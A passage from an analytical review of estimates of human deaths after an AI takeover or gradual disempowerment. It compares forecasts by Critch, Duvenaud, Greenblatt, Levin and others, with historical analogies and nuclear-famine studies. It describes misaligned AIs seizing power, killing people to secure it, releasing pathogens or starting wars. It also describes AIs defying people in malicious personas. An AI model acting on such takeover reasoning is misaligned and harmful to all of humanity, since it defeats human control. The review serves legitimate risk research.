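Kulveit and colleagues share Critch's concern about the economy, but their argument works even if nobody welcomes human extinction. They think economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't function without people. AI that replaces human labour and thought weakens both kinds of influence.

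David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote the paper, described the process on the 80,000 Hours podcast in August 2025. He said that once machines are better surgeons than people, it will seem irresponsible to put a human in charge of an operation. Investors will see little reason to fund human education. Western governments have treated their citizens well for the last two or three centuries, he argued, because free citizens made their countries richer. If most people instead depended on a basic income, they would have the time and a strong reason to campaign for a larger one, and governments that restricted them would be more stable than those that didn't. Machines would also create more and more of the culture and exchange ideas among themselves, and that culture could become hostile to people.

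Duvenaud called good advice from aligned AI the biggest reason for hope. But he noted that people can see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it, as with the First World War. Governments might also keep fully loyal AI for themselves and release public versions that won't help anyone organise against the state.

Gradual economic replacement doesn't have to kill anyone, and the paper treats extinction only as a plausible result, most obviously if people can no longer afford food. The term "existential risk" in the title of the peer-reviewed version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), doesn't necessarily mean deaths.

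*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) quotes the philosopher Leonard Dung, who thinks extinction is the most likely form of permanent disempowerment by AI, though that could still mean a probability below 50%.

*Gradual Disempowerment* contains no probability estimate, but two of its authors have given theirs elsewhere. Duvenaud told the podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, that he put the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%. He meant the destruction of almost everything he values, and added that "maybe we're not literally dead". As an example, he imagined AI forcing people to become poor digital copies that nobody ever runs. That would probably count as death under Greenblatt's definition, which covers unwanted rewiring of the brain, but Duvenaud's "doom" is still broader than mass death.

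His estimate also depends heavily on what he values. Wiblin asked how much lower it would be if he considered a future full of competing intelligent beings good, even if their actions seemed ugly to him now. Duvenaud said 5–10%, mostly for the risk that a stable power would lock in the wrong values. His forecast of events hadn't changed, so at least 60 percentage points of his "doom" are futures that somebody with different values might welcome. Many people might die in those futures, but he didn't say how many. Wiblin also asked him to divide his estimate between gradual and sudden disempowerment, but he gave only the total. Four months earlier, the title of Doom Debates' *Top AI Professor Has 85% P(Doom)* (2025) put his figure at 85%.

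David Krueger, another of the paper's authors, leads the nonprofit Evitable and is a professor at the University of Montreal's Mila lab. In a January 2026 essay for a study of human resilience to AI, he wrote that complete disempowerment and extinction "could be more likely than not" (Krueger, 2026). He was answering a survey question that he thought wrongly took humanity's survival for granted. He expected AI to surpass human intelligence across the board in about five years unless the world changed course. His estimate covers both a quick takeover by rogue AI and the gradual route, so it doesn't show how likely he thinks the gradual route is. His wording is also weaker than a claim that this outcome is more likely than not.

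### Whether the two routes overlap

One of Critch's readers doubted that gradual economic replacement would last long enough to kill anyone. The reader argued that AI able to run every industry without human help could also design terrible weapons, so even if people kept control of it, someone might kill everyone deliberately or by accident long before farms disappeared. Extinction after a loss of control would belong to the first category.

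Critch replied that his two estimates did not overlap. If people lost control of an AI that then killed them by expanding industry, he counted their extinction under the 35%. The 50% covered only cases without such a loss of control. He agreed that if everyone were dead by 2035, losing control of AI would be the most likely cause. Gradual economic replacement matters in his forecast because it could cause extinction as late as 2050.

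Critch's estimates of 35%, 50% and 15% add up to 100%, so they leave no probability for a separate catastrophe in which people use obedient AI to kill everyone. He and Tsimerman later described several such catastrophes. In one, automated defences draw countries into a world war. In another, a robotics company under attack from governments releases a pathogen and keeps the vaccine for its own staff. Critch may have included such cases in the 50%, since he lists armed conflict among the ways the gradual route could kill people. If so, part of that figure is a forecast of war rather than economic replacement. If he left them out, his categories are incomplete.

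In Doom Debates' *Andrew Critch vs. Liron Shapira* (2024), a debate with the programme's host, Critch argued that extinction is more likely to be slow than fast. According to the programme's summary, he thinks humanity will avoid being killed by self-improving superintelligence but will die out more slowly. This is his most likely scenario, but the summary overstates his confidence, as he gives people a 65% chance of surviving early AGI. His 35% risk of losing control would still be one of the higher published estimates for a fast disaster.

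Duvenaud thinks people will probably lose influence gradually until machines run much of the military, and that a coup or another rapid seizure of power will follow. Under Critch's rule, deaths after such a late takeover would count as loss of control, even if decades of economic change had made the takeover possible. Moving these cases from one category to the other wouldn't change Critch's total of 85%, but it would matter to anyone using his 50% as an estimate for a gradual takeoff, because slow progress can end in a sudden takeover.

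Something could also interrupt the process before it killed anyone. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including *Gradual Disempowerment*, for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. Mass unemployment could lead to strikes, riots or a government shutdown of data centres. Christiano's view that people would try hard to stop others dying suggests that the first famines would provoke a response. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, people fail to stop the process only because their votes have lost influence and they have lost their military advantage by the time they go hungry. If the hunger came first, they might still be able to stop the process.

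### Whether people could still afford to live

People who lost their jobs could still have other income, such as rent or government payments. Suppose *Y* is the world's total income, *s* is the share that people receive, *N* is the number of people and *c* is what it costs to keep one person alive. People can collectively afford to live as long as

*sY* ≥ *Nc*

If people's share of income fell to 1% while total income grew a thousandfold, they would have ten times as much income as the whole world has today. Everyone would starve only if their share fell almost to zero or the cost of living rose faster than their income. Most people could starve sooner if a few owners received the whole 1%, but that would be mass death without extinction.

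Wiblin put to Duvenaud the optimistic case that if people own all the AI systems, the profits will flow back to them and make them richer than ever. Duvenaud replied that ownership hadn't protected earlier elites. English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but most of the new wealth went to others. Kings with absolute power became figureheads. In the same way, people might formally own a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's without understanding or controlling it, and their property rights might stop meaning much.

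These examples are better evidence for disempowerment than for death. Duvenaud himself said the aristocrats ended up only a little poorer in absolute terms. He acknowledged that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people wouldn't keep a small share of income forever, and called this one of the fuzzier parts of the argument.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes how people could keep such a share. A fairly stagnant human economy could continue beside a booming and increasingly self-contained AI economy, as long as the AI respected people's property rights over physical capital. Inequality among humans might rise at first and then fall. This condition fails early in Critch and Tsimerman's story, because the robots keep their own earnings and some countries ban people from owning highly intelligent ones. The story is less likely if voters would never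 grant machines those rights, although AI could also acquire property by operating illegally or through human fronts.

Governments could pay people who owned nothing. Duvenaud's argument that states only look after citizens they need is too strong, since many countries spend heavily on retired people. But retired people can vote, and younger voters expect to grow old. If automation made elections meaningless, neither fact would protect the unemployed. They could starve if the government stopped paying them, even if it wasn't hostile to them. However, supporting everyone would take a tiny part of the output of a vastly larger economy, so a government that cared about them even slightly might keep paying.

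The cost of keeping people alive might not stay low. Duvenaud expects a long period in which most goods and services get cheaper and people live in luxury. The danger comes later, when the machine economy has doubled so many times that land or energy becomes scarce. An acre that supports between 10 and 100 people could then run millions of simulated minds, and the rest of society might see using it for humans as criminally selfish. In the inequality, *c* would rise because each person would be using increasingly valuable land or energy.

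This could take much longer than Critch allows. Growing the economy to a thousand times today's size takes about ten doublings. At one doubling every four years, the rate in Christiano's test for a gradual takeoff, growth starting in 2030 would reach that size around 2070. To reach it between 2040 and 2050, the economy would have to double every one to two years. These dates are calculated from assumed growth rates, and scarcity could begin sooner if machines competed for farmland in particular. But if growth stayed near the four-year rate, deaths from this cause would probably occur after 2050 and more than ten years after AGI.

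A reader asked Critch how people could protect the industries that serve them if they had no economic, political or military power. Critch replied that they couldn't, and that "almost by definition" people must keep some economic or political power over machines to avoid extinction. For that reason, he wants the world to give permanent priority to health care, farming and other human industries, and he chose to build a health company himself. But people without power could also survive if whoever held it, human or machine, chose to keep them alive. Another reader thought this was the only way they could survive, because anything specifically human would soon be tiny compared with the machine economy.

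Critch's 50% therefore depends on his assumption that this kind of charity would almost never happen. Someone could accept the rest of his forecast but think people would survive half of the gradual replacements he expects to be fatal. Their probability of extinction from gradual replacement would be 25% instead of 50%, and their total would be 60% instead of 85%.

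## Estimates of how many people die once AIs hold power

Unlike Critch, Ryan Greenblatt expects that AIs holding power would often keep people alive. In his 2025 notes for Redwood Research, he guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, on average about 50% of the people now living will die. He puts the chance of extinction within 300 years at about 25%.

Greenblatt wrote the notes because someone else expected far fewer deaths than he did, but he also rejects the view that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone. He calls the notes low-effort and regretted that LessWrong promoted them, because he thought the subject deserved a better post. Still, he gives numbers for most steps of his estimate, so readers who disagree with one can change it and recalculate the total.

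### How Greenblatt reaches 50%

Industrial expansion causes the most deaths in his estimate. AIs with full control of the Earth might boil the oceans or take the living world apart for energy and materials. Greenblatt thinks this would kill everyone if the AIs had no reason to prevent it. He estimates how often they would have a good enough reason as follows:

1. There is an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a slight reason to keep people alive.
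2. If they do, there is a 20% chance that a slight reason isn't enough. That leaves 68%, which he rounds to 70%.
3. There is a 30% chance that the AIs care much more, giving human survival over a thousandth of their total concern. This would overcome most of the obstacles, so he lowers the 20% to about 15%. The chance that people are spared rises to 72% (derived).
4. Some AIs may not want to expand quickly at all. He adds a little for this, which brings the total to about 75%.

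The other 25% is his chance that industry kills a high fraction of people.

AIs could also kill people to win power or to keep it. An AI without complete control might see the survivors as a threat, and failed attempts to take power could kill people before another AI succeeds. Greenblatt thinks this could kill most of humanity or almost nobody. If industry doesn't wipe everyone out, he expects the struggle for power to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance that it kills everyone.

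Finally, some AIs might want people dead, or want to alter them so much that it amounts to death. Humans feature heavily in AI training, so an AI could end up with unusual preferences about them. An AI might also harm people to carry out a threat against another power that cares about them. Greenblatt gives this cause an 8% chance of killing many people and a 4% chance of killing everyone. He doubts the chances are higher, because an AI that reflected on its aims would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the people now alive.

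| Cause of death after a takeover | Expected share killed | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 30% | 15% |
| The struggle for power, if industry hasn't killed everyone | 25% | 5% |
| AIs that want people dead | 7% (derived) | 4% |
| All three | about 50% | about 25% |

The derived 7% assumes that when such AIs kill many people but not everyone, they kill about 70%, as Greenblatt's figures imply for industry.

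To combine the causes, Greenblatt starts with the 25% chance that everyone dies in a takeover. In the other 75% of takeovers, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds roughly 25 points and brings the expected share of people who die to about 50%.

Multiplying the shares that survive each cause gives nearly the same answer. If 70% survive industrial expansion, 75% survive the struggle for power and 93% survive AIs that want people dead, then 49% survive all three. The same method gives a 22% chance of extinction, slightly below his rounded 25%. Both calculations assume that the causes are independent. AIs that readily kill people to win power may also be less willing to shelter survivors afterwards. If so, the deaths would overlap and the total would be lower.

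Greenblatt doesn't say how likely a takeover is to kill more than half of humanity. A rough estimate derived from his figures is 34–48%, and most of that range comes from the struggle for power. An average toll of 25% could mean a one-in-four chance that nearly everyone dies, or that about a fifth of people die almost every time and more than half die only in the 5% of cases that end in extinction.

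He has since become more pessimistic. In the discussion beneath the Redwood Research notes, he put the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity at about 35%. He also raised his estimate of the chance of something effectively like extinction, apparently from the same cause, from 15% to about 25%. If the expected death toll from industrial expansion also rose by ten percentage points, to 40%, his total would be about 58% instead of 50% (derived).

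### Why a slight reason might be enough

Greenblatt's 85% matters so much because AIs would give up very little by keeping people alive. An AI that plans to settle the universe loses something by waiting, since cosmic expansion keeps carrying distant galaxies out of its reach. He thinks this delay would account for most of what AIs lose by sparing people. Sheltering people would take a month or less, and he estimates that this would lose the AIs well under a billionth of everything they could eventually own. Leaving the Earth habitable and building more in space would probably delay them by less than a year, for a loss he estimates at around a billionth. Keeping only digital copies of people might lose them a trillionth.

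Christiano makes much the same argument. He points out that a trillionth of humanity's present resources is about $100 a year, and that most societies would pay more than that to preserve the environment or to avoid killing people they hardly care about. He has also said that a takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions, which fits the ratio derived from his 2023 breakdown.

AIs might spare people because they care about them a little. Christiano notes that humans, the one highly intelligent species we know, would give more than a millionth of their resources to weaker creatures, although kindness was not a goal of their evolution. AI companies, however, do train their systems to imitate people and to be helpful to them. One species is weak evidence about minds in general, but it makes it harder to be nearly certain that AIs wouldn't care about people at all.

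AIs could also spare humans because of what others might give them in return. If the AIs met aliens who cared about humanity, the aliens might offer them something in exchange for keeping humans alive. An AI might also suspect that it was living in a simulation whose makers reward good treatment of humans. Greenblatt also considers acausal trade, a bargain between parties that can never communicate. An AI might spare people because it predicts that a civilization elsewhere would, in return, devote some resources to what the AI wants.

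Greenblatt relies on these ideas more than on kindness. In the discussion, he gave about a 35% chance that AIs would care enough to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive, though in another reply he put the chance of slight kindness nearer 50%. He gave about a 75% chance that trade would provide enough incentive to keep people alive, assuming that the AIs take acausal trade seriously and that nobody offers more for a different outcome. If the 35% and the 75% were independent, the chance that AIs had at least one of these reasons to spare people would be 84% (derived), close to the 85% in his notes. But he accepts that they are correlated. If humans, after reflection, wouldn't bother to rescue strangers in another world, he would expect less from both aliens and AIs.

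Someone who accepted his 35% for kindness but thought trade had no chance of working would expect nearly 80% of people to die after a takeover (derived). Much of the difference between 50% and 80% therefore depends on trade with beings whose existence nobody has confirmed.

William MacAskill, a philosopher who writes about the long-term future, is more hopeful about survival. Commenting on Hutchinson (2026), *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, he said that if AI disempowers humanity, the chance that the human species survives past 2100 is above 50% and maybe 80% or more. He estimates that all of present civilization needs about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, so it would be enough if a tiny fraction of AIs cared a tiny amount about keeping humans alive. They might do so out of nostalgia, to keep promises to the humans who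 helped them, or to use people in experiments.

MacAskill's 80% is close to Greenblatt's 75% chance of avoiding extinction, but the scenarios MacAskill considers include peaceful losses of control, in which he expects most people to feel fine. His 80% is also only the chance that the species survives, and humanity would count as surviving even if a disaster killed more than 99% of people and left a few million alive.

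### Impatience, competition and neglect

Greenblatt's 20% chance that an AI's slight concern for people fails to protect them covers three problems. One is that an AI might be so impatient that a month's delay would lose it far more than a millionth of what it wanted. He thinks this is less worrying than it sounds, because impatient AIs would gain less from a long effort to take over the world and would be more willing to accept a deal with people.

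Competition between AIs is a bigger problem. Suppose several AIs are racing to build factories and can't agree to slow down. Going a few days faster hardly increases what they can all acquire together, but it may give the fastest AI a much larger share. Any AI that stopped to protect people would fall behind, so people could die even if every AI preferred that they live. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover.

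The AIs might also never act on a small wish to keep humans alive. People and organizations are bad at acting on very small wishes that have little to do with their main work. Someone who would gladly give a dollar to save a rare snail usually doesn't look for a way to do so. Greenblatt thinks AIs running a huge industrial programme might do better. He considers it plausible but unlikely that they would fail to act on a wish they knew they had.

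A reader suggested that an AI might also need more resources if it cared about whales and chimpanzees as well as humans. It might then have to protect whole ecosystems, which would be much harder than building shelters for one species. Greenblatt conceded the point, though he expects AIs to care more about human preferences than about those of other animals.

### The case that nearly everyone dies

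Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the book's online supplement, they accept that AIs may end up with some humanlike preferences, but they think people would survive and flourish only if the AIs cared about exactly that.

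Soares and Yudkowsky think an AI's other preferences would distort any small preference for preserving people. People who love nature might rid the wild of agonizing parasites if they could, and an AI that liked humans would probably want to change them too. An AI that wanted free people to get what they want could grant every wish, including somebody's wish for humanity's destruction. It could also hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or decide that nearly all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematode worms. These are illustrations, and Soares and Yudkowsky expect the actual outcome to be stranger.

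People survive in several of these futures, so they support the claim that slight concern wouldn't produce a good future much more strongly than they support the claim that everyone would die. But Greenblatt's definition of death can include editing people against their will, so some of the disagreement is about what counts as death.

Soares doubts that a deal with aliens is more than 50% likely, because it is such a specific outcome. He thinks most versions would involve something that people would call death, such as destroying their bodies and selling scans of their brains. Greenblatt replies that keeping people physically alive takes only slightly more resources than scanning them, and that buyers who cared about humans would probably care what humans wanted. Soares hasn't published a careful probability for his view. When he argued with Christiano about whether slight kindness would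 save people, he said he hadn't really tried to quantify his confidence and wasn't sure he would go above 90%. The exchange moved him somewhat towards thinking that AIs might keep people around and warp them instead of killing them.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky disputes a different argument about trade, that comparative advantage would lead superintelligent AIs to keep humans as trading partners. Economists use this principle to show that a country can gain from trade even if its partner is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky replies that the principle assumes that both partners continue to exist. Humans might produce less from the sunlight that falls on Earth than AIs could, in which case the AIs would gain more by taking it. Owners similarly sent horses to glue factories when the horses' work no longer covered the cost of their hay.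 This is a good answer to the claim that human labour will protect us, but Greenblatt's argument doesn't need people to produce anything, because his imagined buyers would pay for their survival.

#### Valuing people slightly and spending slightly

A commenter on the Redwood Research notes objects that an AI could care slightly about humans and still give them nothing. He values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents, but he would buy only peaches rather than spend 1% of his fruit budget on apples. Likewise, an AI might prefer a universe with humans to an otherwise identical one without them, and still choose an extra galaxy over the Earth every time. Even a billionth of its resources would be a vast amount in absolute terms. Another commenter calculated that the matter needed to keep one person comfortable could do about as much computing in one second as all of today's computers could in 3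 billion years.

Greenblatt replied that he means an AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources however rich it becomes. He thinks people often care this way, and that even fairly committed utilitarians, who want to produce as much welfare as possible, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He conceded that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to spare anyone.

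His critics think training is more likely to produce that kind of AI, or one whose kindness disappears as it reflects on its aims. Greenblatt considers respect for existing creatures' wishes a fairly natural preference that could arise without much deliberate effort. Neither side can test its view on a superintelligence, so a probability near 0% or 100% needs a stronger argument than either has given.

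Readers also argued that if an AI's small preferences matter, so do its small harmful ones. They said an AI with a slight urge to make the Earth beautiful or cure cancer might act on it in a way that killed everybody. Greenblatt replied that he had already included this case in the category of AIs that want people dead, and that an AI could remake the Earth and still keep people alive elsewhere using few of its resources.

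#### A reader who gives 10–15% to AIs caring at all

A reader of the Redwood Research notes accepted that slight concern for people could lead AIs to save them, but put the probability that AIs would have any such concern at no more than 10–15%. He assigned about 1% to preferences learned in training, 1% to acausal trade with humans in other branches of the universe who had solved alignment, and 5–10% to trade with aliens, whether or not the AI ever met them.

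His case against learned preferences is that people who could make an AI care about humans in the right way would probably have prevented the takeover, and that a failed attempt would more likely produce an AI that ran crude simulations of humans praising its work. The objection is reasonable, because a takeover is evidence that training went badly, but it doesn't seem to justify 1%. An AI could care slightly about people and still want power far more, as colonists have seized land without wanting all its inhabitants dead.

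He also thinks aliens' kindness wouldn't be enough unless they regretted humanity's absence in a way that a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for.

The reader didn't estimate a death toll. Replacing Greenblatt's 85% with 10–15%, without changing the rest of the model, would raise expected fatalities to about 92–94% (derived). That is close to the position of Soares and Yudkowsky, who agree with Greenblatt about how industry would kill people and how few resources it would take to save them.

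### Whether a takeover could kill only some people

Greenblatt's average includes many takeovers in which a substantial minority dies. John Clark Levin, who published his own estimate on LessWrong in 2026, thinks such outcomes are unlikely. His probabilities cover all futures, including those without a takeover:

- 29% that everyone dies, or that only a tiny fraction survives in zoo-like conditions
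- 8% that superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people
- 63% that it kills fewer than 1%

Levin says this comes to about 89% expected fatalities given takeover. The figure follows if, on average, half of humanity dies in the 8% of futures with intermediate death tolls. Those futures then add 4 percentage points to the 29 from the deadliest outcome, for a total of 33. Dividing 33% by 37%, the combined probability of the two deadlier outcomes, gives 89%.

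This calculation leaves out any takeover that kills fewer than 1% of people. If such takeovers made up 13 of the 63 percentage points, the expected death toll given takeover would be 33 divided by 50, or 66% (derived). So his 89% is the expected death toll only in futures where superintelligence kills more than 1% of humanity, and it exaggerates his disagreement with Greenblatt. His overall probability that more than half of humanity dies must lie between 29% and 37%, still well above Christiano's 2023 estimate of 11% for mass death from takeover within ten years of powerful AI.

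Levin mainly argues that people would resist desperately if they saw the oceans starting to boil. They might defeat the AI early, but otherwise it would exterminate them to remove the threat. He thinks an AI is unlikely to care enough about people to disarm them instead of killing them, but not enough to mind causing billions of accidental deaths. He also expects societies to hold up until their defences fail and then collapse, just as death rates in a pandemic can soar once hospitals and drug factories stop working.

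He compares takeovers to plane crashes. Most airliner accidents kill nobody. Of those that kill anyone, about half kill everyone on board, and only a few kill around 35% or 50%, because few combinations of speed and angle do that. One important weakness of the analogy is that passengers share one aircraft, whereas people live on different continents with different governments, food supplies and defences. An AI could also stop killing once the survivors could no longer threaten it.

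Levin's doubts about rationality are harder to answer. Greenblatt's argument depends on AIs working out how few resources it would take to spare people, and acting on that. Levin says that when today's AI systems defy people, they have usually slipped into a deluded or malicious persona. A rogue superintelligence that did the same might kill people even if doing so badly harmed its own interests. Greenblatt allows for irrational AIs that neglect people, but he gives no separate probability for this kind of breakdown.

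A commenter, Linch, reached a similar conclusion under Hutchinson's essay in May 2026. He thought through how a takeover would happen and found a death rate near 35% implausible. He considered tolls below 5% or above 95% more likely, even in very violent takeovers. But Greenblatt's 35% is an average across all takeovers that don't cause human extinction, so Greenblatt needn't expect any single takeover to kill 35% of people.

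Linch's view would still slightly raise the chance of mass death. If every takeover killed either 2% or 98% of people and the average was 50%, half of takeovers would kill most of humanity, compared with the 34–48% implied by Greenblatt's figures.

### What changes in a gradual takeoff

Greenblatt gives no separate death toll for a gradual takeoff, but several of his inputs depend on how strong the AIs are and how many rivals they have. The input for the struggle for power would probably change most. An AI only a little smarter than humanity would be vulnerable to missiles, sabotage and competing AIs. One reader argued that such an AI would want to release an engineered virus as soon as it had enough robots to manage without people. Only an AI that had suddenly pulled far ahead could safely ignore us, and Greenblatt thinks such a jump is unlikely.

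Greenblatt answered that AIs can also build up power slowly without killing anyone. In *AI 2027*, the massacre at the end made almost no difference to the AIs' hold on power. An earlier massacre would have added risk and provoked a stronger response. He also questioned how much an AI would improve its chances by killing 90% of people instead of 30%.

He cites human coups, which are often surprisingly bloodless. Readers replied that coup leaders usually want people to rule, and that even those who only want mineral wealth must avoid sanctions to sell it. AIs with a fully automated economy would have neither reason to spare people. The comparison works better early in a gradual takeoff, when AIs may still need human workers and allies. Greenblatt thinks killing fewer people could help an AI keep those allies for a transitional period. That incentive would last only until robots could replace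 the humans it needed.

Having several rival AIs would probably raise the chance that most people die. A gradual takeoff gives more developers time to build powerful systems, and the more rogue AIs there are in different situations, the more likely it is that at least one would benefit from a pandemic. Each might also attack early for fear that another would move first. One reader worried that an AI would start a nuclear war for this reason, although Greenblatt thinks even a large one would kill well under half of humanity. If the rivals survived the struggle, they could then enter an industrial race in which slight concern for people wouldn't be enough to keep them alive.

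Failed attempts would add to the deaths, since weaker AIs are more likely to try and lose. However, a failed attempt might frighten governments into preventing the next one, which would reduce the chance of takeover. If no AI ever succeeded, the people killed in the failed attempt would count as deaths without a takeover. Greenblatt also notes that safety measures could save many of these people even if an AI eventually took over.

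Sparing people might also delay an AI for longer in a gradual takeoff. Greenblatt's estimate that moving everyone into shelters would take less than a month assumes a fairly fast takeoff, though even ten months would be a tiny loss to a patient AI. Timing matters more for acausal trade, which requires an AI able to work out what distant strangers would give in return for sparing people. Greenblatt thinks AIs could probably work this out before industrial expansion killed people. A weaker AI that needed to kill people to win power might do so before it understood the possible trade.

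If a gradual takeoff doubled the expected toll from the struggle for power, from 25% to 50%, total expected fatalities would rise from about 50% to 67%. If the AIs' need for human allies cut that toll to 10%, the total would fall to 41%. Both totals are calculated with the multiplication used earlier and assume that the other causes stay unchanged. More of the changes discussed above point towards a higher toll than a lower one, so Greenblatt's 50% is probably somewhat low for a takeover by weak, competing AIs. It may be too high for a takeover in which AIs gather power patiently and never need to fight.

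### An example with Shlegeris's estimate

All these death tolls assume an AI takeover. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, estimated on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026 that a takeover in the next ten years was about 35% likely. He mostly agreed with Greenblatt about what would follow. Multiplying 35% by Greenblatt's 50% gives expected fatalities of about 17% (derived).

This average includes takeovers that kill only a tenth or a third of people, so it isn't the chance that most people die. The 34–48% range for mass death given takeover implies about a 12–17% chance that a takeover happens in the next ten years and most people die as a result. The corresponding chance of extinction is about 9% (35% times 25%). These figures exclude deaths without a takeover, but Shlegeris said takeover was the main reason he expected massive loss of life in the next decade.

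The deaths could also come after the ten years end. Shlegeris's deadline applies to the takeover, while Greenblatt allows 300 years for extinction and sets no deadline for the 50% figure, which counts only people alive today. Suppose the takeover is equally likely in each of the ten years and the deaths always follow three years later, roughly the gap in *AI 2027* between humans losing control and the massacre. Takeovers in the last three years would then cause no deaths before the deadline, and expected fatalities within the decade would fall from about 17% to 12% (derived). If people died because of slow industrial growth, the gap could be much longer.

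## Historical comparisons and physical studies used to judge the death toll

Greenblatt, Levin and Critch estimated their death tolls mainly by reasoning about what AIs would want and how people would react. Outside evidence comes from historical cases in which populations collapsed after a stronger rival or a better machine arrived, and from studies of how many people a physical disaster could kill.

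### Large mammals, conquered peoples and horses

Many arguments about AI risk compare people facing superhuman AI to animals facing early humans. Freitas-Groff reports in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) that about half of megafauna species, large animals such as mammoths, went extinct soon after humans arrived. These extinctions were spread over about 36,000 years, partly because people reached different continents at different times. Hunting probably caused many of them, though researchers still disagree about how much a changing climate contributed.

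To turn this into a probability for AI, Freitas-Groff has to choose which species to average over. If he counts only humans, the chance that a newly dominant species wipes out a given large animal is about 50%. The average across all great apes is about 6%, because he knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven species. Across all primates, it is about 0.1%. He also considers other comparisons, including past inventions and faulty products, and puts the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, a range that mostly reflects the choice of comparison.

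The extinction figures also understate how often humans killed most of a population, because a species that lost 90% of its members and then recovered counts as a survivor. Other differences point the other way. Mammoths bred slowly, lived in fewer places than people do and couldn't organise against the hunters, and humans design AI. Freitas-Groff still leans towards thinking the animal figures are too low, because an AI's absolute level of intelligence should matter as well as its lead over humans, especially if it can improve itself.

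Death tolls from conquest have varied widely. Estimates for the Americas differ a lot, but many historians think the indigenous population fell by as much as 90% in the 150 years after 1492. Smallpox, measles and other imported diseases caused most of the deaths, and war, forced labour and the loss of land made the toll worse. The conquerors didn't plan most of the epidemics and often wanted the victims as workers. An AI carries no diseases, so it wouldn't start epidemics by accident as the conquerors did, but it might be able to cause one on purpose.

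*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, published by the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, uses the Dutch surrender in 1940 to argue that AIs could take control without killing many people. The German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the whole country then surrendered. Most Dutch deaths came later, during the occupation. The Germans deported and murdered about 100,000 Jews, roughly three-quarters of the country's Jewish population, while most other Dutch people survived. Survival after the surrender depended largely on the occupiers' aims, from which we can infer little about an AI's aims.

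Horses are the usual comparison for economic replacement. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by nearly 90%, from about 25 million around 1920 to about 3 million by 1960, after tractors, trucks and cars took over their work. The average decline was about 5% a year. Owners sent many of the animals to slaughter, as Yudkowsky's remark about glue factories suggests. But horses live for only 20 to 30 years, so much of the decline could have happened because owners stopped breeding replacements. Among people, who live much longer, falling births alone wouldn't count as mass death.

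Horses also couldn't own property, vote or strike. Americans still keep several million of them, mostly for pleasure, though this didn't help the horses alive in 1920. The survival of some horses fits MacAskill's guess that AIs might keep some people around out of nostalgia.

### Whether a nuclear war would kill most people

A commenter on the Redwood Research notes thought Greenblatt's estimate of the death toll was too low because nuclear weapons already give AIs a way to take over and are more dangerous to people than to machines. An AI might start a nuclear war as soon as it had just enough robots, power and factories to rebuild afterwards.

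Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear war would kill less than 25% of people. He expected the initial exchange to kill under a billion people directly and saw no strong argument that the cold weather afterwards would kill far more. The commenter then asked an OpenAI chatbot, whose answer roughly matched Greenblatt's view, and conceded the point.

Published research on famine gives the commenter more support than that. In 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in the journal Nature Food how many people would go hungry after wars of different sizes. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would block sunlight for years. The researchers ran a climate model with six different amounts of soot, used the results to predict harvests and fish catches, and calculated how many people each country could feed by the end of the second year. Four of their cases show the range:

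| War | Soot (million tonnes) | Killed directly | Without food after two years | Share of people without food (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smallest | 5 | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| India and Pakistan, medium | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 21% |
| India and Pakistan, largest | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% |
| United States, its allies and Russia | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

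The shares are based on the 2010 population of the countries studied, which was 6.7 billion. Greenblatt's limit of a billion direct deaths fits these results, but famine raises the total share killed in the largest war to more than three times his 25%. The largest war is the only one that kills most of humanity.

The regional wars also weaken Levin and Linch's claim that a toll of around 35% is implausible. They were thinking of takeovers, in which an AI might go on killing after the war. But if an AI started a regional war and then had no reason to kill anyone else, about a third of humanity could die.

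Xia and colleagues assumed that countries would stop trading food, that stored food would run out in the first year, and that farmers wouldn't switch to hardier crops or build greenhouses. Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024) tested how much such assumptions matter in *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine*. They kept the 150 million tonnes of soot and changed how people responded:

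- With no trade and no adaptation, the world could feed 15% of people.
- If countries still didn't trade but rationed food, wasted less and gave people priority over livestock and biofuels, it could feed 51%.
- Adding greenhouses, seaweed, cold-tolerant crops, sugar made from wood and protein made from natural gas would raise this to 68%.
- With all these measures and continued trade, there would be enough for 109%, so everyone could eat.

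The same amount of soot could therefore starve 85% of humanity or nobody. In another scenario, 49% of people would starve, so deaths from the explosions could push the toll over half.

Rivers and colleagues describe their results as upper limits on how many people would survive, because they left out the explosions, further fighting, hoarding and economic collapse. Trade may not continue either. In *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) modelled food trade between countries and found that a severe loss of sunlight would cut many countries' imports by 50–100%.

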